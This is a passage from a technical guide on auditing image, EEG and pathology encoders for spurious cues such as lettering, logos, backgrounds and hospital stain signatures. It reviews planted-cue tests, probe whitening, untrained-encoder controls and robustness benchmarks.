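5. Look for agreement between two unrelated methods. Five attribution methods agreed about the watermark in Clark and colleagues' clean models, so agreement between heatmaps is not enough. The other evidence should come from a different kind of measurement, such as masking or a breakdown of errors.

The planted-cue test with its control checks whether the model uses the cue. To find out whether using the cue causes errors, the auditor also needs labelled inputs that resemble those in the intended application. A reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is less demanding, with one randomisation check and measures of faithfulness and stability.

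### The X-ray and truck findings

Kauffmann and colleagues reported much stronger confirmation for CLIP's use of a logo on trucks than for PubMedCLIP's use of lettering on X-rays:

| Check | Lettering on X-rays | Logo on trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-cue test | Not reported | Passed |
| Untrained or clean model | Not reported | Partly, through other trained encoders |
| Control cue of equal visibility | Not reported | Not reported |
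| Randomly chosen pairs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two unrelated methods | Partly | Passed |

For the trucks, the pictures and the basic network design were the same for every encoder, so the logo's visibility alone can't explain why BiLRP linked it only in CLIP. With the logo on all 400 test pictures, 55.1% of the CLIP-based classifier's errors were pictures wrongly labelled "garbage truck", the class the logo came from. That share would have been 12.5% if the errors were spread evenly over the eight classes, and it stayed below 15% for the other encoders. A neutral patch of the same size would still be worth testing, but general distraction would not concentrate the errors in one class.

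For the X-rays, the differences between the two collections are good evidence that the source matters. The claim that lettering explains this effect rests on BiLRP and LRP heatmaps, which are closely related methods and may both favour bright text. The pairs in the supplement all match scans of the same class from the same source, so they can't show whether lettering still dominates when the scans come from different sources.

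Two simple tests would help to settle it. An auditor could paint over the lettering on the 25 negative scans from GitHub, with equally large patches painted elsewhere as a control, and count how many of the 10 false positives disappear. They could also paste the marker from the National Institutes of Health films into the upper right corner of those scans. If Kauffmann and colleagues are right that the classifier treats this marker as evidence against COVID-19, its COVID-19 scores should fall. Comparing all 25 scores before and after would reveal smaller effects than counting changes among the 10 errors.

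## Measuring what downstream classifiers inherit

Even after a test confirms that an encoder responds to a cue, it is still unknown how much this harms the people who build classifiers on it, because one classifier may ignore a cue that another depends on.

### Why a linear probe favours strong cues

Developers usually train a linear probe with a small penalty on its squared weights, which stops the weights from growing without limit. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this penalty favours the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In terms of the main directions of variation, the penalty is proportional to

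Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the embeddings along direction k, and vₖ is how far the probe's score moves when an embedding moves one standard deviation in that direction.

Suppose lettering has a variance of 25 in an X-ray encoder's embeddings and the state of the lung has a variance of 1. If a linear probe is penalized on its squared weights, moving its score by one point per standard deviation adds 1/25 = 0.04 to the penalty through lettering and 1 through the lung. For a scan with a lettering value of 5 and a lung value of 1, both of which point to disease, the smallest weights that give a score of 1 are 5/26 for lettering and 1/26 for the lung, so lettering supplies 25/26, or 96%, of the score. The probe relies more on lettering only because lettering varies more, and it would rely more on the lung if the variances were reversed.

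A probe can keep relying on lettering even when some training scans have lettering that suggests the wrong label. This is because an embedding may have thousands of numbers, and the probe can fit a few exceptions using incidental noise in the numbers that don't encode the lettering. Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as large as the core feature. As they added noise features, the ordinary probe did worse on new data in which the cue no longer predicted the label.

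Their remedy is to whiten the embeddings before training the probe, which means rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The penalty then treats all directions alike. Whitening requires no knowledge of the cue and no extra labels. For the simulated data, their theorem implies that a probe trained on whitened embeddings gets about 0.97 points of a typical score from the core feature and 0.02 from the cue. But as the match between cue and label approaches 100%, the same formula gives about 0.5 to each, so whitening offers much less protection when the training data contain hardly any exceptions.

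On the Waterbirds photographs, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher with whitening than with the raw embeddings, and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which rescales each embedding dimension separately and leaves the correlations between dimensions unchanged. Whitening also helped on the CelebA portraits but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to accompany contradictions. Negation words may not be a high-variance feature there, and a classifier may need them anyway.

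Whitening can also magnify noise when the embedding has about as many dimensions as there are training examples, such as when a hospital has 2,000 labelled scans and a 2,048-dimensional embedding. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

### A planted logo on truck pictures

The logo test described earlier measures this kind of reliance directly. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings from four encoders, then scored them on the 400 truck pictures (50 per class) before and after pasting the logo onto each picture.

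With the logo added, the classifier built on CLIP got 322 pictures right instead of 340, a drop from 85.0% to 80.5%. The classifier lost one picture with SimCLR, two with an encoder trained on labels, and none with Barlow Twins. Both CLIP scores come from the same pictures, with and without the logo. A gap of 18 between separate sets of pictures could plausibly be chance, but here the loss would be within the range of chance only if the logo had also corrected at least 34 of CLIP's original 60 errors, which is hard to believe. The concentration of errors in the "garbage truck" class also suggests that the loss was not chance, since those errors involve 43 pictures, about one in eight of all the pictures of other trucks.

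Small gaps between encoders are less informative because the study's supplement reports inconsistent accuracies. For CLIP on the unaltered pictures, it gives 86.6% in the text and 85.0% in a table, and its two figures for SimCLR differ by almost three points. The size of the drop alone is also a poor basis for choosing an encoder. Even with the logo on every picture, the classifier built on CLIP was about as accurate as the one built on Barlow Twins (80.5% against 80.2%), and without the logo it was much more accurate.

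The test is also a worst case. If one picture in ten carried such a logo in practice, overall accuracy would fall by about half a point. Accuracy on the pictures with the logo would still fall by 4.5 points, and a developer who looked only at the average would probably miss that larger drop.

The logo was easy to read from CLIP's embedding, but the classifier presumably learned to link it with garbage trucks from its own labelled training pictures, so "inherit" is a slightly misleading word. An auditor could separate the encoder's contribution from that of the training data by pasting the logo onto an equal share of every class in the training set and retraining the classifier. If the drop disappeared, the developer could solve the problem without changing the encoder.

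### Fish pictures with people in them

For the 16 fish classes, Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to find the test pictures that contained people, instead of planting a cue. They reweighted these pictures so that no class counted for more than 10. Without the reweighting, the six classes in which anglers are common would have dominated the result.

| Encoder | All fish pictures | With people, reweighted | Without people |
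|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

All four classifiers did worse on the pictures with people than on the full set. This includes the classifier built on the encoder trained with labels, whose explanations focused on the fish, so the reweighting or the difficulty of the pictures probably accounts for part of the drop. Only the Barlow Twins classifier did worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them, by 5.5 points. The CLIP classifier did slightly better when people were present.

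The sample is also small. The 16 classes contribute at most 10 pictures each, or 160 in total, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The drops for CLIP (2.7 points) and SimCLR (3.6) cannot be distinguished from the drop for the supervised encoder (2.0). The 7.5-point drop for Barlow Twins is more convincing, though it could shrink in a larger test.

The pattern of errors adds some evidence for SimCLR. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of the wrong predictions were for one of the six classes where people are most common, compared with 55.4% for the encoder trained with labels. This fits the idea that a person in the picture pushes the classifier towards those classes.

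The last column of the table also limits how strong the "suppression" of fish features can be. Explanations of similarity showed almost no response to the fish in SimCLR, Barlow Twins or CLIP. Yet classifiers built on these models were about 80% accurate on pictures without people, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 classes. The embeddings must contain a lot of information about the fish, or about surroundings that differ between species. Repeating the test with anglers edited into and out of the same photographs would show how much the people themselves affect the classifiers' predictions.

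All four encoders in the truck and fish tests are ResNet-50 networks, and SimCLR, CLIP and Barlow Twins date from 2020 and 2021. The drops are evidence about those encoders, so a developer using a newer one should repeat the tests.

### Text prompts and multimodal chatbots

Dreyer and colleagues found that text prompts resist spurious correlations better than linear probes do, but handle printed text and ambiguous names worse. This is probably because the two methods get their weights from different sources. A probe trained on ImageNet learns whatever appears with each label, including the bird feeders in hummingbird pictures. A prompt isn't fitted to those pictures, but it carries every meaning of its words, and CLIP's text encoder learned to match words with images that contain them as printed text.

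The choice of test cases affects the comparison between prompts and probes. Dreyer and colleagues found many of the misleading pictures by looking for ones that CLIP scored highly with a text prompt, which biases the comparison against prompts. They also added 50 known cues from Neuhaus and colleagues' study of ImageNet classifiers, which biases it against probes trained on ImageNet. The direction of each result is plausible, but the size of the gaps depends on the mix of test cases.

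Templates such as "an image of..." helped more against printed text than with ambiguous names, and larger CLIP models did better on every kind of failure. Neither templates nor larger models protect a developer who needs a probe because no short text describes the classes. The melanoma classifier that treated redness as harmless was such a probe.

Multimodal chatbots are also downstream models, since they pass a vision encoder's output to a language model that answers questions about the picture. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them for spurious cues. A language model proposed objects that often appear with a target, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed the proposed object. The researchers then asked each chatbot whether it saw the target in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

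On a standard set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. When the target was not in the picture, the cue made the model 26 times as likely to report it. Telling the chatbots about the cue in the prompt hardly helped. The vision encoder's embeddings showed a similar bias when measured on their own, so the bias comes at least partly from the encoder.

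These gaps are upper estimates of a typical cue's effect, because Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest gap for each object, though they checked that the gaps exceeded those from random rankings. They also compared different photographs with and without each cue, so a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for reasons unrelated to the missing road.

### Does fine-tuning remove the cue?

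Fine-tuning changes the encoder's own weights, so it could in principle erase a bad habit. Whether it does depends on the new training data. Consider a unit in the network that is active only when a picture contains lettering. If none of the fine-tuning pictures has lettering, the unit stays at zero and training leaves its connections alone, apart from any general shrinking of the weights. The old response to lettering will still be there when a picture with lettering arrives. If lettering does appear and goes with one class, training will strengthen the response. Only pictures in which lettering leads to mistakes give training a reason to weaken it. (Units in real networks are seldom so specialised, and fine-tuning on other features can disturb them too.)

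PubMedCLIP, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, is consistent with this account because it still matched X-rays by their lettering. However, fine-tuning on radiology images may also have encouraged it to use lettering.

The whitening experiments are indirect evidence, because Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned their networks before fitting the probes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 50 epochs on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures have the expected background. Whitening the embeddings and fitting a new probe to the same pictures gave the 13.5-point gain. Fine-tuning had evidently left the background easy to use but had not destroyed the information about the birds. Whitening gave a similar benefit with a DINO encoder fine-tuned for 120 epochs. The team did not fine-tune on balanced data, so the experiments cannot show how much of the reliance on background came from pretraining.

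A developer should therefore repeat the planted-cue test after fine-tuning. A better average score is no evidence that the cue has gone.

### Comparing with an untrained encoder

A flaw in a downstream classifier may come from the network's design, the labelled data or the probe rather than from pretraining. One control is to repeat the whole test with an untrained encoder that has the same design but random weights.

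Two studies of encoders for EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) show why the control is worth running. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, trained probes on frozen embeddings from two pretrained encoders, REVE and BIOT, and from untrained copies. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Task | Encoder | Pretrained | Untrained |
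|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Healthy, mildly impaired or demented (Korean hospital) | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 |

On the Korean recordings, the untrained network scored 9 to 10 points higher in each of three runs, though all the runs used the same 1,187 recordings. Simple hand-designed features, such as signal strength in each frequency band, outperformed all five pretrained encoders that Zare tried on this task.

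Pretraining may have led REVE to discard information that matters for dementia, much as contrastive training can suppress a small digit. The scale of the inputs may also explain the result. The frozen encoders received the Korean signals in volts, where typical values are a few hundred-thousandths, while the seizure recordings had been rescaled to a standard spread. A pretrained network may perform poorly on inputs with an unfamiliar scale. Zare does not settle the cause, and an auditor who gets such a result should check the preprocessing before attributing it to the pretraining.

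Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, ran the same control on six EEG models. The untrained copy matched or beat the pretrained one for three of the six models on sleep staging and three on emotion recognition. However, two random initialisations of the same untrained design differed by 0.030 AUROC on average, and by 0.115 in one case, so a single untrained copy is not enough.

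Jeon and colleagues also found that choosing the encoder layer with the best test score, instead of the best validation score, inflated a probe's result by 0.034 on average. An auditor who searches the layers for the one that shows a cue most clearly can overstate the cue in the same way.

After full fine-tuning, the pretrained models did better on average than their untrained copies in 23 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, but only five of these gains were more than twice the variation between training runs. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) reports more favourable results for pretrained models. Most beat ordinary task-specific networks after fine-tuning, though only five beat the better of those networks with a linear probe. The two results are compatible because a network can beat a different design even if pretraining helped it little. If pretraining contributes little to a fine-tuned classifier,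 the classifier's flaws are more likely to come from the data used for fine-tuning.

The control is harder to use with photographs because an untrained image network would probably classify trucks so poorly that a logo could hardly lower its accuracy. The better control is again a trained encoder whose training did not favor learning the cue.

Two other controls take less work because they need only the embeddings. One is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which shows how well it can score without any real signal. In Zare's seizure test, the average score over 100 shuffles was 0.502, compared with 0.793 with the real labels. The other is to train a probe to predict which dataset each recording came from. For all five encoders, this probe perfectly separated the Korean recordings from a Western dementia dataset, even when both groups were the same size.

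Perfect separation of the two datasets means that information about the source is available to any probe whose accuracy it would improve. It does not show that a dementia classifier uses this information, or whether the difference comes from the equipment, the data preparation or the patients. A developer who pooled the datasets, with most of the dementia cases in one, would repeat the conditions that misled the COVID-19 classifier.

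## Worked example: hospital and scanner signatures in pathology encoders

Pathology encoders carry a source signature much like those in the X-ray and EEG collections. Researchers have measured it, shown how it affects downstream classifiers and tried several repairs, so pathology provides a fairly complete example of an audit.

### How a slide gets its signature

A laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts it into thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a whole-slide image. This is far too large for an encoder to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles and discards the empty background. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues used tiles about an eighth of a millimetre across in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024). The average number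 of tiles per slide ranged from 2,500 to 11,300, depending on the hospital.

Hospitals preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue differently. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch breast-cancer patients, tiles from Utrecht are visibly more purple than those from Nijmegen. Two crops of one tile share these traits, so self-supervised training can use them to match the crops unless its augmentations change them. Even a network pretrained on non-medical images captures them. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that such a network's features identified with 70% accuracy which institution had contributed a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with more than 140 contributors.

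### Counting neighbours

A readable signature does little harm if similarity still follows the tissue. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this with a robustness index. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile, by cosine similarity, and computed

R = neighbours with the same tissue class / neighbours from the same hospital

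with both counts added up over all tiles. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 1 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours match the tissue and eight match the hospital, so R = 6/8 = 0.75. The five that match both count in the numerator and the denominator, which pulls R towards 1. PathoROB, a later benchmark, leaves these five out and divides the number of tumour tiles from other hospitals by that number plus the number of normal tiles from hospital A, which gives 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. This score runs from 0 to 1, while R can exceed 1, so the two are not comparable.

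De Jong and colleagues applied the ratio to ten encoders, using 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. On these tiles, random embeddings would score about 1, and an encoder that sorted perfectly by cancer type and ignored the hospital would score about 4. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Even Virchow2 therefore scored much closer to random embeddings than to an encoder that ignored the hospital.

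When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, the researchers also checked which hospitals the neighbours that had voted for it came from. With five hospitals, about 20% of those neighbours should come from the tile's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

### Building the bias into the training data

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and others, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents PathoROB, which covers 20 encoders and about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, classifiers could identify a tile's hospital from its embedding with 88–98% accuracy, and every encoder had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range of index scores as 0.463 to 0.877.

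To find out how much this harms downstream performance, the PathoROB researchers trained linear probes on deliberately biased data. They kept the number of tiles, the share of each tissue class and the share of each hospital fixed, and changed only how classes and hospitals were paired, raising Cramér's V between the two in steps from 0 to 1. The main test tiles were balanced, so knowing the hospital could not help predict the class.

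The 2024 study by Kömen and colleagues had used a similar design with tumour and normal tiles from two Camelyon hospitals. Each training set had 30,000 tiles:

| Cramér's V | Hospital A: normal / tumour | Hospital B: normal / tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 / 7,500 | 7,500 / 7,500 |
| 0.33 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 5,000 |
| 0.67 | 2,500 / 12,500 | 12,500 / 2,500 |
| 1 | 0 / 15,000 | 15,000 / 0 |

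The test set reversed the pairing, with normal tiles from hospital A and tumour tiles from hospital B. Accuracy fell from more than 90% at V = 0 to below chance (50%) at V = 1, and the drop was already significant at V = 0.67. This test is harsher than PathoROB's because a probe that used only the hospital would score 0% here but 50% on balanced tiles.

The training data at V = 1 contain no exceptions, so the features the probe uses depend on the encoder. Kömen and colleagues found that the directions in which embeddings vary most, which linear probes tend to use, separated the hospitals well. At the intermediate levels, newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow did somewhat better than older ones, even though a classifier could predict the hospital more accurately from their embeddings.

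### Correcting colours and embeddings

The usual remedy in pathology is stain normalisation, which shifts each tile's colours towards a reference. After Kömen and colleagues applied two common versions, a linear classifier could still identify the hospital for most encoders, with accuracy above 97% on Camelyon and above 80% on lung-cancer slides from five sources. Normalisation improved tumour detection after biased training, but accuracy at V = 1 stayed below chance.

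Batch correction estimates how each hospital shifts and scales each embedding value, then undoes the change. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that in PathoROB, combining batch correction with stain normalisation did not eliminate the accuracy losses. BIFOLD describes the reduction in risk as substantial but incomplete.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, got less encouraging results from ComBat, a standard batch-correction method, in whole-slide classification. They classified each slide with an aggregator, a trained network that combines the slide's tile embeddings into one prediction. They tested six encoders with two aggregators on four tasks, raising V from 0 to 1 in the training slides while keeping the test slides balanced. Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against V, so a classifier that stayed at 85% accuracy throughout would score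 85.

ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 combinations, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It raised the score in 9 of 12 combinations on the Camelyon slides but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast-cancer subtypes, where one encoder's score fell from 85.7 to 77.2. A likely reason is that when one hospital supplies most cases of a disease, part of the difference between hospitals is a difference between diseases. ComBat is meant to preserve biological variation, but separating that variation from hospital effects becomes harder as V rises.

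More varied training data can also help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in stain and scanner. Several were robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### A margin for every tile

The PathoROB index has a weakness on Camelyon, where it uses only 11 neighbours per tile. Most of these share both the tile's tissue and its hospital, and the index ignores them. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports that only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, depending on the encoder. Two encoders' scores could therefore be based on quite different sets of tiles.

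Their alternative, published in July 2026, searches outwards from each tile until it finds the five nearest tiles of each informative kind:

margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Here d₁ is the average cosine distance to tiles with the same tissue from another hospital, and d₂ is the average distance to tiles with different tissue from the same hospital. If d₁ = 0.20 and d₂ = 0.30, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A positive margin means tissue matters more than hospital for that tile, and a negative margin means the reverse.

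On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and it was positive for 13 of 20 encoders. Even with Virchow2, about 13% of tiles had a margin of zero or less. The worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin with every encoder.

Grisi and colleagues then repeated PathoROB's biased-probe test and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost. For example, a two-class probe that falls from 60% to 50% has lost all of its above-chance accuracy, whereas one that falls from 95% to 79.2% has lost about 35%. Encoders with higher median margins lost less. The rank correlation was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on both other datasets. It was between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test tiles came from hospitals or cohorts outside the training data.

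An auditor can therefore estimate the risk from frozen embeddings before anyone trains a classifier, although the tiles need tissue and hospital labels. The older index predicted the losses almost as well (0.86 to 0.92), so the margin's main advantage is that it gives every tile a score. An auditor could check whether the low-scoring tiles share a tumour type or a hospital, but Grisi and colleagues have not yet tested this.

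Robustness on one dataset does not guarantee robustness on another. Midnight-12k ranked seventh of the 20 encoders on Camelyon and first on the other two datasets. Its pretraining on TCGA probably explains only part of its lead on the dataset drawn from that archive, since other encoders trained on TCGA had no comparable advantage.

### Fine-tuning on rescanned tissue

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which needs no diagnostic labels and, unlike batch correction and stain normalisation, changes the encoder itself. SPECTRA uses PLISM, a public dataset in which researchers stained neighbouring sections of 46 tissue types in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners. This gives 91 aligned images, so the same location can be compared across stains and scanners.

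Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Take a tile from one combination and compare it with all 900 tiles from the other.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the tile's embedding moves closer to its counterpart at the same location and away from the other 899.

The loss is similar to SimCLR's, with a restained or rescanned tile in place of an artificially altered view. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so those traits cannot help identify the right one. SPECTRA freezes the original weights and trains small added weight matrices (LoRA adapters) that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters. The best versions appeared after 100 to 200 training steps.

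The developers applied it to seven encoders, and all seven improved on the PathoROB index and on 38 slide-classification tasks. Three of them show the pattern:

| Encoder | PathoROB index | Slide classification (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The index gains are somewhat inflated because the developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each encoder to keep. This problem does not affect the slide-classification results or a retrieval test with two scanners and three stains that SPECTRA had not seen in training, although the tissue locations were the same as in training. Across scanners, the encoders found the matching tile among 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Across stains, the range rose from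 56–83% to 88–93%.

Fine-tuning also worsened calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, for four of the seven encoders. On one classification benchmark built from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. In TCGA, each source code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the fine-tuned encoders may have lost a shortcut that had raised their scores. They may also have lost real biological information, because neighbouring sections do not contain exactly the same cells, and SPECTRA trains the encoder to ignore the difference. Repeating the benchmark with whole hospitals held out of the probe's training data would help distinguish these explanations. If the original encoder still scored higher at the held-out hospitals, a hospital shortcut would be an unlikely cause.

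Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, had reported similar gains in July, raising the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings clustered by hospital, with no relation to whether the tissue was cancerous. Afterwards they clustered by whether the tissue was cancerous, with no relation to hospital, although the fine-tuning had not used data from those hospitals. The paper does not disclose the training objective or data, so other groups cannot reproduce the method or look for the causes of any side effects.

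A new encoder can reach a similar index without this kind of repair. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 0.892 for an encoder trained with random changes to the stain colours. Training took about ten days on 32 GPUs, so someone who already has an encoder can reach a similar index with much less compute by fine-tuning it for a few hundred steps.

### Whole slides and patients

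Most of this evidence concerns single tiles, whereas a pathologist diagnoses a patient from whole slides. Slide-level tests have begun but are small. Carretero and colleagues used two hospitals per task and only two-way classifications. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that produce one embedding per slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Only one encoder had a positive median margin, and in the biased-probe test the four lost 6.5% to 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, averaged over all levels of bias.

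There is even less evidence about patient outcomes. Filiot and colleagues included survival prediction among 63 slide-level tasks, and the average score over all the tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 after fine-tuning. That shows somewhat better prediction on existing records. None of these studies tested whether a more robust encoder leads to fewer wrong diagnoses or better treatment.

A useful next test would be to scan the same patients' slides on two machines and count how many diagnoses change. AUROC can miss such changes because it does not depend on a threshold. If a new scanner lowered every cancer score by the same amount, a clinic with a fixed threshold would refer fewer patients even though the AUROC stayed the same.

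## Deciding whether a larger or more diverse encoder would help

An auditor who has confirmed that an encoder relies on a spurious cue may be able to replace the encoder instead of repairing it. The replacement is usually a larger network, one trained on more images, or both. Whether it relies less on the cue also depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the content of its training images. Released encoders often differ in size, number of training images, and the strength of this correlation, so comparing two of them seldom shows which difference mattered.

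### Size, quantity and correlation change together

Dreyer and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were better at separating real members of a class from misleading pictures. But their largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on DFN-5B, a heavily filtered corpus, while the next largest, ViT-L/14, was trained on DataComp, so network size, amount of data and filtering all changed between the two. (The letter in each name gives the network's size, from B through L and H to bigG, and the number is the patch width in pixels.)

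The test pictures also favoured the larger models over ViT-B/16, because Dreyer and colleagues found many of the pictures by searching for ViT-B/16's mistakes. The fairest comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, both trained on DataComp, though these also differ in patch size.

### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) is an attempt to separate the effects of size and data. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal, they kept the background on which the model did best (the easy group) and the one on which it did worst (the hard group), if the two differed by more than 5 points. The dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The small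 model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

These are the results for six of the 21 CLIP models they tested:

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
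| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Five times as much data of a similar kind reduced the drop by only 0.9 and 1.6 points. Even these reductions may overstate the benefit, because the model that selected the photographs was trained on LAION-400M. A much larger network reduced the drop by nearly half, and so did better-filtered data without a larger network.

The drop in points also shrinks as a model gets more accurate overall. On LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 made 1.75 times as many errors on the hard group as on the easy group, and ViT-bigG/14 made 1.85 times as many. By that measure, the larger network was no less affected by the change of background. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they adjust for accuracy instead by comparing each model's hard-group accuracy with the value predicted from its easy-group accuracy.

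Classifiers trained on ImageNet generally had smaller drops, as small as 7.7 points. This is weak evidence that ImageNet training is safer, because a test built from one CLIP model's mistakes will tend to be harder for related models. Earlier tests built around the failures of ImageNet classifiers had the opposite bias.

### How many of the errors come from the background?

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, questioned whether backgrounds cause most of CLIP's accuracy drop on CounterAnimal. Their method groups similar image patches, hides one group at a time from CLIP's attention, and measures how far the similarity score falls. They count an error as background-driven if the most important patches lie mainly outside the animal.

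A ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. These errors affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. Suppose a polar bear's shape adds 5 points to "polar bear" and 6 to "brown bear", and snow adds 2 to "polar bear". On snow the model answers correctly, 7 to 6. On grass it answers "brown bear", 6 to 5, and all the evidence for that answer comes from the animal. A heatmap of the grass picture can't show that the model got it wrong because the snow was missing.

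*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) ran a more direct test by masking out the background before classifying the animals. For two large CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed, so backgrounds can't fully explain the gaps in those models.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a new test, COVAR, by using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 backgrounds each. They ran 18 models on it, including SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two newer families of image-text encoders. The last column below multiplies each model's error rate by its share of background-driven errors:

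| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | WebLI | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1 |
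| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3 |

The more accurate models mostly made fewer errors that were not driven by the background. Between ViT-L/14 and ViT-bigG/14, accuracy rose by 1.9 points but the rate of background-driven errors stayed the same. These counts have the weakness described earlier, and edited pictures can contain artefacts, but the results give little reason to expect a larger encoder to fix reliance on a background cue.

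Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. This was true of the DataComp models, where backgrounds drove 14.2% of errors with 16-pixel patches and 23.6% with 32-pixel ones. For OpenAI's models, the share was higher with 16-pixel patches (15.6%) than with 32-pixel ones (14.0%).

### More images of the same kind

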